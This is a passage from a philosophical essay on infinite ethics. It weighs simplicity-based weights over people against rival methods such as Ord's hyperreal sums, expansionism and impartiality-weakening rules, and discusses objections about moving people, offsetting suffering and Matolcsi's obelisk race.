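These choices are especially awkward if the weights are supposed to measure how real things are. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* lists this as one reading of probability, with the objection that it seems arbitrary which worlds are more real. Matolcsi adds that we could never find out which ones are. If the other side of his room had very little "reality fluid", he wouldn't notice when he walked there.

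Alternatively, Dai interprets the weights as how much one cares. His 2007 argument for this was that once we stop reasoning as if we had been drawn at random, we no longer need an objective measure for the draw. Scott Garrabrant defends a similar view in *Preferences without Existence*. He cares more about universes that are simpler to describe, without supposing that they are more real.

On this view, two people who use different machines just care about others to different degrees. The drawback is that neither can show that the other is mistaken, even if one uses the code that swaps rooms 0 and 1000.

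Matolcsi agrees that the weights are subjective, but he doesn't see why they should depend on simplicity. He could instead rank universes, and the moments within them, by how dramatic they are, giving the most dramatic universe a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. He finds this about as compelling as using simplicity. Drama is vague, but so is the goodness of a world, which the theory already needs.

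This is a strong objection, because drama weights also have a finite sum and would handle infinite totals just as well. Looking for simple laws has served science well, which gives defenders of simplicity a reason to think that simple universes are more probable, but not a reason to care more about people with short addresses in a universe we already believe in. Matolcsi notes that Garrabrant's essay doesn't discuss weights within a universe.

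Someone who gives up objective weights can still judge some weights to be better than others. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi writes that there is no objective morality but that, by his own values, some ways of making moral decisions are better than others. He is willing to overrule a formula when its results seem wrong to him.

### The arbitrary choices in rival methods

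Rival methods must also make arbitrary choices. In *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), Toby Ord doesn't discount anyone and lets totals be infinite. He uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinite and infinitely small ones, and represents an infinite sum by its sequence of running totals. For an endless row of people at welfare 1, the running totals are 1, 2, 3 and so on, which Ord calls ω. If everyone is at 2, the total is 2ω. If one person in the first row gains 1, the total rises to ω + 1, so there is no paralysis.

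The method needs an ultrafilter to decide when two sequences are the same number. An ultrafilter is a rule that counts some sets of positions as "large", and two sequences are equal if they match at a large set of positions. For every set of positions, either the set or its complement must be large. Ord's example is 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, whose running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. The sum is infinite and positive if the set of odd positions is large, and infinite and negative if the set of even positions is large. So the choice of ultrafilter, like the choice of universal machine, can determine whether a world is good or bad.

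Having to choose an ultrafilter is worse in one way than having to choose a universal machine, because we can write down a machine but nobody can fully specify an ultrafilter of the kind Ord needs. Constructing one requires the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume infinitely many selections without giving a rule for making them. But fewer results depend on which ultrafilter we choose. For example, if room 0 is at +1, room 1000 is at −1 and everyone else is at 0, the running total is 0 from room 1000 onwards, so the sum is 0 on every ultrafilter. With simplicity weights, the answer depends on the machine even in this conflict between two people.

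Ord's method also depends on where we start counting. Adding a neutral period before the sequence 1, 2, 3, … lowers its total by ω, even though it only delays everything by one period. To apply the method to people spread through space, we need a central point to count outwards from, and Ord acknowledges that physical space doesn't seem to have one.

Another rival, expansionism, compares worlds by the welfare in growing regions of space and time, which requires matching locations in one world with those in the other. Carlsmith describes an immortal whose days have welfare levels …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, … and an infinite line of people who each live for one day, with the same sequence of levels along the line. There is no obvious way to match his days with places in the line, and different matchings give different results.

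Ord cites work by Zame, Lauwers and Dubey on ranking infinite sequences of welfare. They show that if a ranking satisfies Pareto and ignores any reordering of finitely many terms, it either fails to compare some sequences or requires the axiom of choice. This result doesn't apply to simplicity weights, because swapping two people's welfare can change the score.

Ord asserts only what is true on every ultrafilter. He says, for example, that 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is infinite but has no definite sign. If we did the same with simplicity weights and asserted only what is true on every universal machine, then, provided welfare has a limit, we would get only the answers Pareto already gives. When a change helps some people and harms others, we can use Müller's trick of building in an output to make one universal machine that gives almost all the weight to someone who gains, and another that gives it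 to someone who loses. To get more from the weights, we have to exclude some machines, and the results will depend on which ones we exclude.

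## How to check what the weights reward

The gamma code's weights rank the world where every second person has a good life above the one where only every fourth person does, as Pareto requires. Any other positive weights give the same ranking, provided that welfare is bounded and each person has the same weight in both worlds. If some people gain and nobody loses, some people's weighted welfare rises and no one's falls, so the score rises.

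The weights violate neutrality. In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith is drawn to both principles. He imagines a world with infinitely many people at −1 and a button that adds infinitely many more, and he is sure that pressing it is bad. Yet the worlds with and without the extra people have the same pattern of welfare, and he would not pay to exchange either for a third world of different people with that pattern. Under the gamma code, pressing the button makes things worse. If the first group lives in the even-numbered rooms, the score is −3/4, and filling the odd-numbered rooms lowers it to −1. But the code also implies that the first group's suffering would have been much less bad in the odd-numbered rooms, where they would have scored only −1/4.

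### Whether unequal weights are avoidable

*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman 2024) cites a theorem by Basu and Mitra that makes unequal treatment look less eccentric. If welfare can take enough different levels, any rule that satisfies Pareto and gives every world a real number must sometimes change a world's number when finitely many people swap welfare levels.

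One way out is to leave some pairs of worlds unranked. Goodman and Lederman replace neutrality with the weaker condition that reshuffling the people in both worlds in the same way must not change how the two worlds rank. Their rule subtracts the second world's welfare from the first's, person by person, and adds up the differences. The first world is at least as good if the sum is the same in every order and not negative, or if it goes to infinity in every order. They prove that, for worlds with finitely many welfare levels, this rule compares as many pairs as possible given Pareto, the reshuffling condition and a further condition about mixing worlds together.

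Some pairs of worlds have to stay unranked. Suppose the people in even-numbered rooms are happy in one world and those in odd-numbered rooms are happy in another, with everyone else at 0. If either world were better, swapping each person with their neighbour would show that the other is better. Now consider a third world where only the people in every fourth room, counting from room 0, are happy. The even-numbered world is better than this one by Pareto, so if the even- and odd-numbered worlds were equally good, the odd-numbered world would be better than it too. But swapping the people in the odd-numbered rooms with those in every fourth room would reverse this ranking.

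Carlsmith worries that unranked pairs let people exploit you. Suppose you start with a world where every fourth person is happy and pay a dollar to swap it for the even-numbered world, where every second person is happy. You then trade that for the odd-numbered world, and the odd-numbered world for the one you started with, since neither world is better in either trade. You now have the original world and one dollar less. Giving each world a score prevents this, but the gamma code scores the even-numbered world 3/4 and the odd-numbered one 1/4 merely because of the numbers on the doors.

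Another way out is to weaken Pareto. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, construct a real-valued score that stays the same under every reshuffling, even of infinitely many people, and satisfies a weaker form of Pareto. Such a score exists only if the possible welfare levels contain no set ordered like the positive and negative whole numbers. This allows the levels 0 and 1 but rules out a continuous scale. The score must also be the same for the world with every second person happy and the one with every fourth, because each is a reshuffling of the other. This is a serious drawback, since infinitely many people are better off in the first world and nobody is worse off.

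In *Problems for Impartiality*, the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2022) finds a further conflict when outcomes are uncertain. A dangerous substance threatens two planets. If we leave it alone, there is a 1/3 chance that the first generation on both planets suffers, a 2/9 chance that the next two generations suffer instead, a 4/27 chance that the four after that do, and so on. If we bury it, one planet, chosen at random, escapes, but on the other the suffering comes one step later and lasts twice as long. For example, the 1/3 chance that the first generation suffers on both planets becomes a 1/3 chance that the second and third generations suffer on one planet.

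In every outcome, the same number of generations suffer whether or not we bury the substance, so burying it makes things no better if we count everyone equally. Yet burying it lowers the risk for every generation on both planets. The first generation's risk falls from 1/3 to 0, and the second's from 2/9 to 1/6. With unequal weights, we can side with the people whose risk has fallen. If we count suffering as −1, number the generations from 0, weight them with the gamma code and split each weight between the planets, the expected score is −1/4 for leaving the substance alone and −1/16 for burying it.

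Russell uses such cases to defend giving less weight to people further in the future, a view that many philosophers find outrageous. This view violates only one of the principles he considers, impartiality. He suggests making the discount tiny, and perhaps vague, so that no exact rate is correct. He is confident that the case against impartiality is underrated, but not that impartiality is false.

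Working in the tradition of John Harsanyi, who based the value of a world on what is good for each individual in it, Nebel (2026) reaches a similar result in *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality*. Nebel argues that if we are rational and want only what is best for each of infinitely many people, we must care about some of them more than others. He concludes that, on this approach, value is fundamentally agent-relative, meaning that what is worth promoting depends on who promotes it.

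These arguments help defend simplicity weighting against the complaint that caring unequally is irrational or unfair, but they don't explain why people with short descriptions should count for more. Discounting by time satisfies Pareto just as well. Nebel's conclusion also fits poorly with choosing one machine for everybody, because we would then all have to favour the same people. Each of us could instead choose a machine that makes the people around us easy to describe, but we would then disagree about which worlds are better.

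### Moving people and offsetting suffering

Carlsmith's most direct objection is that the weights can reward moving people even when the move does nothing for them. Suppose only four people exist, each at welfare 1, in rooms 100 to 103. In the gamma code, each of these rooms has a 13-bit codeword, so the world scores 4/8,192, or 1/2,048. If the four move to rooms 0 to 3, the score becomes 25/32, which is 1,600 times as high. The move therefore raises the score more than making all four a thousand times happier where they are.

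He also objects that a few well-placed happy people can make up for endless suffering, and this is true under the gamma weights. Room 0 has half of the total weight, so if the person there is at +1 and everyone else in the infinite row is at −1, the score is 0, the same as for an empty row. If the first four rooms are at +1 and all the others are at −1, the score is 9/16. A world with one happy person in room 0 and nobody else scores 1/2, so adding happy people in the next three rooms and miserable people in the infinitely many rooms after them would count as an improvement under these weights.

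A flatter code softens these results. For example, we could give each of the first 2^100 rooms a 101-bit codeword, made of a 1 followed by the room number in 100 bits, and save the codewords that start with 0 for the other rooms. Moving from room 100 to room 0 then changes nothing. But weights with a finite sum can't stay flat forever. However small one person's weight is, all the people beyond some point in the row together weigh less than she does. If she is at +1 and all of them are at −1, her happiness outweighs their suffering. Carlsmith is right that changing the discount changes the numbers but not the structure of the objection.

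Expansionism, which compares the welfare inside growing regions of space, also rewards moving people closer together. Carlsmith imagines an endless line of planets, each with its own utopia. If the planets are a mile apart and we pull them an inch closer together, a long stretch of the line holds about one extra utopia for every 63,000 it held before. Suppose we also add a billion dystopias, each as bad as a utopia is good. Once the region contains more than about 63 trillion planets, the extra utopias outweigh the dystopias by a growing margin. Under expansionism, the two changes together are therefore an improvement, and they would be with any finite number of dystopias, even though nobody on the planets would notice the inch.

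Simplicity weights justify that trade only up to a limit. Room 0 has half of the total weight, so no rearrangement of distant utopias can make up for a dystopia there. But under expansionism, distances matter only in infinite worlds, because in a finite world the growing region eventually contains everyone. Carlsmith thinks simplicity weighting is worse because it rewards rearranging people even when only four exist.

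### The comparison with coin flips

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replied that the offsetting objection counts people in the wrong way. In the commenter's example, you flip a fair coin until it lands tails, and you choose whether to suffer if this takes more than 100 flips or if it takes fewer than 100. The first option is better because its chance of suffering is one in 2^100, while the second makes suffering almost certain. Yet the first option includes infinitely many bad outcomes (101 flips, 102 flips and so on) and the second only 99. The commenter sees no more reason to count people without weights than to count outcomes without weighting them by probability, and adds that the number of people, like the number of outcomes, depends on where we draw the boundaries between them.

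Another reader answered that the coin's outcomes deserve different weights because some are more probable. The reply was that probabilities don't have to come from counting equally likely cases, and that with infinitely many cases there is no uniform distribution to start from. That seems correct, and it means "infinitely many people suffer" doesn't by itself settle how bad a world is.

The analogy is weaker as a defence of simplicity weights in particular. The coin determines the chances of its outcomes, but nothing in the row of rooms determines the moral weights. Also, only one of the coin's outcomes will happen, whereas everyone in the row exists and everyone at −1 suffers.

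The reply also doesn't help with the four people in rooms 100 to 103. The commenter accepts that in simple cases we can tell people apart and weight them equally. This is a simple case, and simplicity weights give a different answer from counting everyone equally. If we counted people equally in finite worlds and used simplicity weights only in infinite ones, ten people at welfare 1 would score 10 and an infinite row of people at welfare 1 would score 1. Adding infinitely many happy people to the ten would then make the world worse.

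### Obelisks and printed worlds

A defender could also point out that a universal machine doesn't have to use room numbers. If only a few people exist, a program can search the row for the first occupied room. The search instruction takes the same number of bits wherever they live, so moving them from a room with an enormous number to room 0 matters much less than it does in the gamma code. But a person's weight then depends on what else is in the world, which people can change.

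Matolcsi's example is a race to build golden obelisks. In a huge universe with many civilisations, pointing to any particular one takes a lot of bits. If one civilisation builds the biggest golden obelisk, a short program can locate that civilisation by searching for the obelisk. Suppose this shortens the pointer from 200 bits to 50. Everyone living near the obelisk then has about 10^45 times as much weight. They could sacrifice 99% of their welfare to build it, and their contribution to the score would still rise enormously.

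Other civilisations have the same incentive to build a bigger obelisk. Matolcsi thinks the race might do some good at first, by shifting weight from lifeless matter to inhabited planets. But the total weight is limited, so each civilisation soon gains mainly by taking weight from the others. He expects that civilisations could agree to slow the race, but that some would cheat. The obelisk is a joke, and he guesses that a real race would involve something like computing very late digits of π. Still, he doesn't want to put all his resources into outdoing his neighbours, and he distrusts any theory that recommends it.

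The race also undermines the argument for Pareto, which assumed that each person's weight stays the same. Suppose two people have weights 1/2 and 1/4 and welfare 2 and 1, for a score of 1.25. An act raises their welfare to 2.1 and 1.1 but also swaps their weights, because it makes the second person easier to find than the first. The score falls to 1.075, although both people are better off. The score can also rise when both are worse off. If the person at welfare 2 starts with weight 1/4 and the other with 1/2, the score is 1. An act that lowers each person's welfare by 0.1 but swaps their weights raises the score to 1.175.

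Using fixed room numbers doesn't fully solve this, since two people can swap weights by swapping rooms. Expansionism has a similar problem. Carlsmith reproduces a case in which moving people between islands leaves infinitely many of them better off and nobody worse off. Expansionism ranks the result as worse because the move makes happy people less dense in space.

Changing weights also weaken the support from Russell. One attraction of ordinary discounting is that we can choose between acts without knowing how distant people we can't affect are doing. If the weights can change, we may need to know about distant things, because the value of building an obelisk depends on how big distant obelisks are.

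In Matolcsi's other example, people create weight for a whole universe. Suppose our universe has simple laws but will eventually run out of usable energy. Mathematicians write a program for a better universe that has infinite time and resources, and people add scans of their own brains to it. The program is now extremely long, so the universe it describes has almost no weight, and nobody can run the program because our resources are finite. Instead, people print copies of it all over the galaxies. A much shorter program can now generate our universe, find its most common text and run that text as a program. This gives the better universe substantial weight.

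This case matters only to people who use simplicity to weight universes as well as locations within them. The version Carlsmith describes uses ordinary probabilities for universes, and printing a description of a universe doesn't create it. The obelisk is a problem for both versions because it changes pointers within a single world.

Matolcsi thinks the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which penalises slow programs, is too weak to help, even though searching a universe for its largest obelisk takes a long time. He reads the prior as adding about one bit to a program's length each time its running time doubles. Civilisations that arose when the universe was half as old would then have an advantage of about one bit, which a later one could easily overcome with a bigger obelisk.

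### Excluding manipulated descriptions

Matolcsi responds by overruling the formula. If the weights measure how much he cares, he can decide not to care more about people because they built an obelisk, or more about a universe because someone printed its program. Someone who thinks the weights measure how real things are can't do this, because the length of a description doesn't depend on whether they approve of it.

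Exclusions don't bring back infinite totals, because ignoring some programs can only shrink the weights. But it's hard to decide which programs to ignore. If we exclude only deliberate manipulation, a civilisation that builds a huge monument for religious reasons can gain weight by becoming easier to find, while one that builds a physically identical monument to gain weight does not. If we exclude every artificial landmark, people living beside the largest natural one keep their advantage. Any ordinary act that changes what a program can search for may also still shift weight between people, so Pareto could still fail.

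Matolcsi thinks little is lost by giving up an exact formula, because the formula never led people to agree on how much weight each moment gets. But simplicity was supposed to set the weights so that we wouldn't have to decide case by case who counts for more. If we accept short descriptions only when we approve of how they came about, we are still making some of those decisions ourselves.
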